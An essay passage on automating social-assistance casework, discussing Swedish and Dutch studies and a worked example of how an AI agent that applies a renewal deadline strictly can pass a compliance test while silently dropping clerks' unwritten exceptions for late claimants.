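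In Swedish social assistance, the effects of automation depend heavily on what an office does with the time it saves. Goldsmith and Yang report that after software took over routine checks, caseworkers in Mölndal could concentrate on clients and those in Malmö held more follow-up meetings. But Putri and Syahrina, who reviewed research on Swedish automation that included Mölndal, conclude that caseworkers had less direct contact with clients and so less chance to understand their circumstances. Both findings could be right, for different offices or different stages of a case. A city that automates to employ fewer caseworkers is unlikely to get the improvements Goldsmith and Yang describe.

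### Why nobody notices

When a clerk's unwritten judgments disappear, the office's figures may improve. Suppose an office receives 200 late renewal forms a year, and the clerks quietly record 60 of them as on time because the claimant was in hospital or rang ahead. The office then writes a specification for an AI agent based on the regulations, which don't include these exceptions. The agent refuses all 200 late forms and so scores 100 percent when the office tests whether it applies the deadline correctly.

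The records show no exceptions before or after the change. The only trace is a rise in recorded late forms from 140 to 200, which a manager could easily blame on careless claimants. Training the agent on old files wouldn't help, because they list those 60 forms as on time.

Ordinary monitoring has the same gap. Goldsmith and Yang cite Jorna and Wagenaar's Dutch study of subsidies, which found that computer systems recorded what officials decided but not how much discretion they used. An office that relies on such records can't tell which decisions needed a person's judgment, so it can't know what it will lose by automating them.

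The people affected seldom report these losses. A claimant who never knew that clerks used to mention food stamps can't complain when the agent doesn't. In Indiana, this kind of loss came to light only because economists compared counties. Others know they have lost something but don't come back, like some who lost food aid because of late interviews. An office that counts only complaints and appeals can't distinguish these people from those who no longer needed help.

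An office could find out much of this before it automates by asking clerks to note, for a few weeks, every phone call, reminder and favour that doesn't normally go in the file. Some of those favours break the rules, so clerks will record them honestly only if managers promise not to punish anyone for them. After automating, the office could phone a random sample of the people it has refused and ask what happened to them.
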